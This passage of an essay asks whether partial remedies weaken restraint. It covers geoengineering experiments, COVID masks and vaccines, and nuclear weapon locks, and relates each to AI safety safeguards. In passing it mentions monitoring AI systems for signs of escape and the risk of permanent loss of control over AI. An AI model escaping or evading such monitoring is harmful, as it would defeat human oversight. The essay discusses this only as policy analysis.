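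Critics fear that even talking about geoengineering will weaken support for cutting emissions. Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this on 658 Germans. Everyone read about climate change. One group also read about spraying particles into the atmosphere, and another read extra material about the future climate. Each person then received €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets, each of which cost €1 and paid for a 50-kilogram cut in carbon dioxide.

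People who had read about geoengineering bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.22 for those who read the extra climate material and 4.00 for the rest. These differences could have been due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as education and people's sense of moral obligation, reading about geoengineering raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets, a statistically significant increase.

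The adjusted result is less reliable than it looks. The researchers asked about moral obligation after people had read the material, which could have changed their answers, so adjusting for those answers could bias the comparison. They also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished the experiment, mostly for going through it too fast. Still, purchases showed no sign of falling, even among people who thought geoengineering would work, who by Hedlund's conditions had the most reason to reduce their own efforts.

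Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a national carbon tax that would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was 68.7% among those who had first read about geoengineering and 65.5% among those who had not. This gap could have been due to chance. It became statistically significant, at 3.5 percentage points, only after adjusting for factors that included how effective people thought the tax would be, which they were asked after the reading. The vote was also hypothetical, so supporting the tax cost respondents nothing.

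A survey experiment published in 2025 avoided the problem with adjustments by adjusting only for answers that people gave before they read about geoengineering. It surveyed 2,509 Americans and measured support for eight policies, including a carbon tax and subsidies for renewable energy. Reading a balanced account of geoengineering had no significant effect on average support, but it made people less confident that technology could solve global warming without large cuts in emissions.

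Larger and more realistic tests have also found little effect. Facebook messages about geoengineering that reached about 340,000 people barely changed their support for an environmental charity, except when the messages or the people delivering them were extreme.

The way a remedy is described seems to affect support for other measures more than simply hearing about it does. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes an experiment in which support for cutting emissions fell when researchers presented geoengineering as a great solution that left little else to do. Support did not fall when they described the technology neutrally and included its risks. An AI company's announcement that it has solved safety could therefore weaken support for restraint more than the safeguard itself would.

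### Why a remedy might increase support

Merk et al. considered two reasons people might buy more offsets after reading about geoengineering. The news could make climate change seem more serious, since scientists would probably not consider such a drastic step otherwise. Or people could dislike geoengineering so much that they want to make it unnecessary.

In the German experiment, 42% of those who read about geoengineering said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% were less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, so the researchers thought dislike of geoengineering explained the increase better than alarm did.

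That explanation does not apply well to AI. Spraying chemicals into the sky frightens people, but a program that monitors an AI system for signs of an escape probably does not, though people might be alarmed to learn that a company needs one. On balance, the experiments give reason to doubt that cheap AI safeguards would greatly reduce public support for restraint, but little reason to expect the safeguards to increase it.

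### Policymakers who expected people to slacken

In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) put people into groups that had to prevent a simulated climate disaster together, so each person's choice could depend on what others did, unlike in a survey. Four citizens had 100 tokens each and would lose them all unless they contributed 160 between them. A fifth player, the policymaker, also stood to lose money and could use geoengineering at no cost. Only the policymaker knew whether geoengineering had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of preventing the disaster by itself.

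Citizens contributed just as much when the policymaker used geoengineering, but many policymakers expected them to contribute less. When the technology had a 90% chance of working, 99% of policymakers used it, but only 39% did when it had a 10% chance, even though using it could make things worse only if citizens contributed less.

Those policymakers misjudged the citizens, but their caution made sense if they expected the citizens to reduce their efforts even slightly. A policymaker might think the citizens have an 80% chance of raising enough by themselves. If geoengineering has a 10% chance of working, the group's overall chance is 10% plus nine tenths of the citizens' chance, which is less than 80% if the citizens' chance falls even to 77%. If geoengineering has a 50% chance, the group is worse off only if the citizens' chance falls below 60%. If it has a 90% chance, the group is better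 off even if the citizens raise nothing.

A person deciding whether to offer an AI developer a weak safeguard faces the same choice. Even a slight fear that the developer will then take less care elsewhere is enough to justify withholding the safeguard, so a mistaken fear can easily deprive the world of something useful.

In other games, players made less effort to prevent harm when the remedy was good enough. Cherry reports in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* that groups spent more on cutting emissions when they had the option of geoengineering. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) then varied how well the technology worked and how certain its effects were. The option still generally increased cooperation, but players cut emissions less as the technology became more effective and its effects more certain. Players who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to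 cut emissions less, while those it would hurt cut them more to reduce its role.

This result is more relevant to AI than the surveys because the players had competing interests. A developer resembles the players who gain most, since it profits from a system that a safeguard makes safe enough to release. The result also suggests that a strong, well-tested safeguard is more likely to weaken restraint than one that may not work, although restraint would have to fall further to cancel the stronger safeguard's benefit.

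### Governments and fuel companies

Ordinary citizens do not decide how much coal a country burns, and Merk et al. acknowledged that their experiment did not show how policymakers and interest groups would behave.

Olaf Corry disputed the 2025 survey's conclusion that fear of moral hazard should not discourage research on geoengineering, as long as the public heard realistic messages about it. In an email discussion with the climate scientist Mike MacCracken in October 2025, he called this a huge leap. He expected elites to make decisions about geoengineering that were only loosely connected to public opinion, and he saw many other ways the research could be used to justify weaker emissions cuts. A substantial majority of Americans already favours faster action on emissions, so public support is evidently not enough to bring it about.

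Unlike the people in the experiments, a fuel company loses sales when emissions are cut, so it gains from any argument for delay. It can make that argument to politicians without believing it. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests will "surely exploit" geoengineering as another reason to do too little. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, not a measurement. An AI company could similarly cite a cheap safeguard when lobbying against a limit on capability, whether or not its engineers trust the safeguard.

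In *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues model solar geoengineering so cheap that one country could use it alone and change the climate for everyone. Countries acting separately may cut their emissions more or less than they otherwise would, depending on how much damage that country's geoengineering would do. If the damage would be severe, the others have a reason to keep the planet cool enough that no country is tempted to use it.

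MacCracken compares geoengineering to a makeshift tourniquet and thinks people are arguing over its quality while the patient bleeds. He is no longer very worried about a slide back to fossil fuels, because solar and wind have become the cheapest sources of electricity. That reasoning depends on the permanent solution paying for itself. A power company can save money by replacing coal with solar panels, but an AI developer that holds back a model usually loses the revenue. If a partial remedy distracts people from restraint in AI, there is therefore no falling price to sustain support for it.

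Research can also make a partial remedy less tempting. Ocean iron fertilisation means adding iron to the sea so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Critics warned that field tests would create a moral hazard. According to *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, more than a dozen experiments instead cast doubt on whether the method worked, and policymakers turned to other ways of removing carbon. Good results might have had the opposite effect. Still, the episode supports testing AI safeguards in public and publishing the failures, since it is harder to justify delay by pointing to a safeguard that people know is weak.

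### Masks and vaccines

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some health officials worried that masks would give people a false sense of security. Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran the largest test of this, a randomised trial covering 600 villages in Bangladesh. In villages where the team gave out masks and encouraged people to use them, 42% of people wore one properly, compared with 13% in the other villages. People there were also slightly more likely to keep their distance from one another (29% compared with 24%).

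American phone data suggest some compensation. Youpei Yan and colleagues found in 2021 that people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after their state required masks, and went to restaurants more. States often introduced mask rules while businesses were reopening, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the masks. The two findings are compatible, because someone may go out more often in a mask and still stand well back from other people.

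The evidence on vaccination is similar. Liam Wright and colleagues compared vaccinated British adults with similar people who were still waiting, and found little evidence that the vaccinated followed Covid rules less. But the study relied on people's own reports, and Britain was in lockdown for much of the period, so people had few chances to take more risk.

Governments relaxed precautions in response to vaccines far more than individuals did, and they did so openly. New York lifted most of its remaining restrictions on 15 June 2021 because 70% of its adults had received at least one dose. The state deliberately traded some of the added safety for freedom, which could be a good trade because vaccines made each infection much less likely to kill. Officials could also bring the rules back if deaths rose, whereas nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control over AI.

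The journalist Maia Szalavitz argued for relaxing rules further in *Harm Reduction Is the Best Approach for COVID and Drug Addiction*, a Scientific American opinion piece from that summer. She had been to an outdoor jazz party in New York where guests had to prove they were vaccinated or had tested negative, but still had to wear masks unless they were seated, eating or drinking. She wanted officials to drop such rules and concentrate on crowded indoor spaces.

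Szalavitz's main argument comes from the psychologist Alan Marlatt, who noticed that smokers and drinkers aiming for complete abstinence often treated one lapse as total failure and gave up trying. She expected people to react the same way to rules that demanded constant caution. She also cited a study in which compliance with the strictest rules was twice as high in the countries with the most public trust. The study is good evidence for honest communication, but it does not establish that looser rules would have saved more lives.

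The argument applies only loosely to AI, because a company does not get discouraged the way a dieter does. But its managers might abandon a safety programme if critics treated anything short of a full safety case as worthless.

### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, because a few rivals control them and one rival's mistake could endanger everybody. The partial remedy is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. It protects against thieves and rogue officers but doesn't stop a leader who has the code from ordering an attack.

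In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting these locks to weapons it kept in Europe. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), it also cooperated with the Soviet Union on them, because a safer rival made the United States safer too. RAND suggests that the United States may want to help China with AI safety for the same reason.

Pakistan, which first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, was a harder case. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might get hold of one of its weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan guard them, with equipment including helicopters and night-vision goggles. American officials also considered sharing the locks but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials suspected that American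 devices might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

Supporters of sharing locks with new nuclear states expected fewer accidents and thefts. Opponents argued that locks could lead those states to keep their weapons readier for use. Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which is itself a safeguard. With good locks, its generals might have felt able to keep the weapons assembled and closer to the border.

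Suppose an assembled weapon carries 20 times the risk of unauthorised use that a dismantled one does, and a lock removes 90% of that risk. An assembled weapon with a lock still carries twice the risk of a dismantled one without a lock. Locks therefore reduce the risk in a country that already keeps its weapons assembled, but increase it if a country assembles its weapons because locks are available.

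The American spending and the cooperation with Moscow are documented, but both predictions about the effect of the locks are conjecture. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range missile that its army might have to move close to the front in a crisis. Indian plans for a rapid invasion are enough to explain this apparent shift to readier deployment, and there is no public evidence that better security played any part. Nobody can count the accidents that locks prevented either, because no country is known to have had an unauthorised nuclear explosion, with or without locks.

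AI developers probably have a stronger motive to compensate than nuclear states do. A country can deter its enemies with a weapon it keeps in storage, whereas a developer earns little from a model that nobody uses. RAND also warns that helping China make its AI safer could make that AI more capable. Training from human feedback made AI systems both better behaved and more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to cooperate on risk-management procedures or incident reports than to give technical help.

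The history of these locks doesn't show how much developers would compensate, but it suggests what evidence to look for. The equivalent of taking a warhead out of storage is giving a model customers, tools or computer access that its developer had previously withheld. If a developer did this soon after adopting an outsider's safeguard, and cited the safeguard as the reason in its internal records, that would be better evidence of compensation than any survey of the public.
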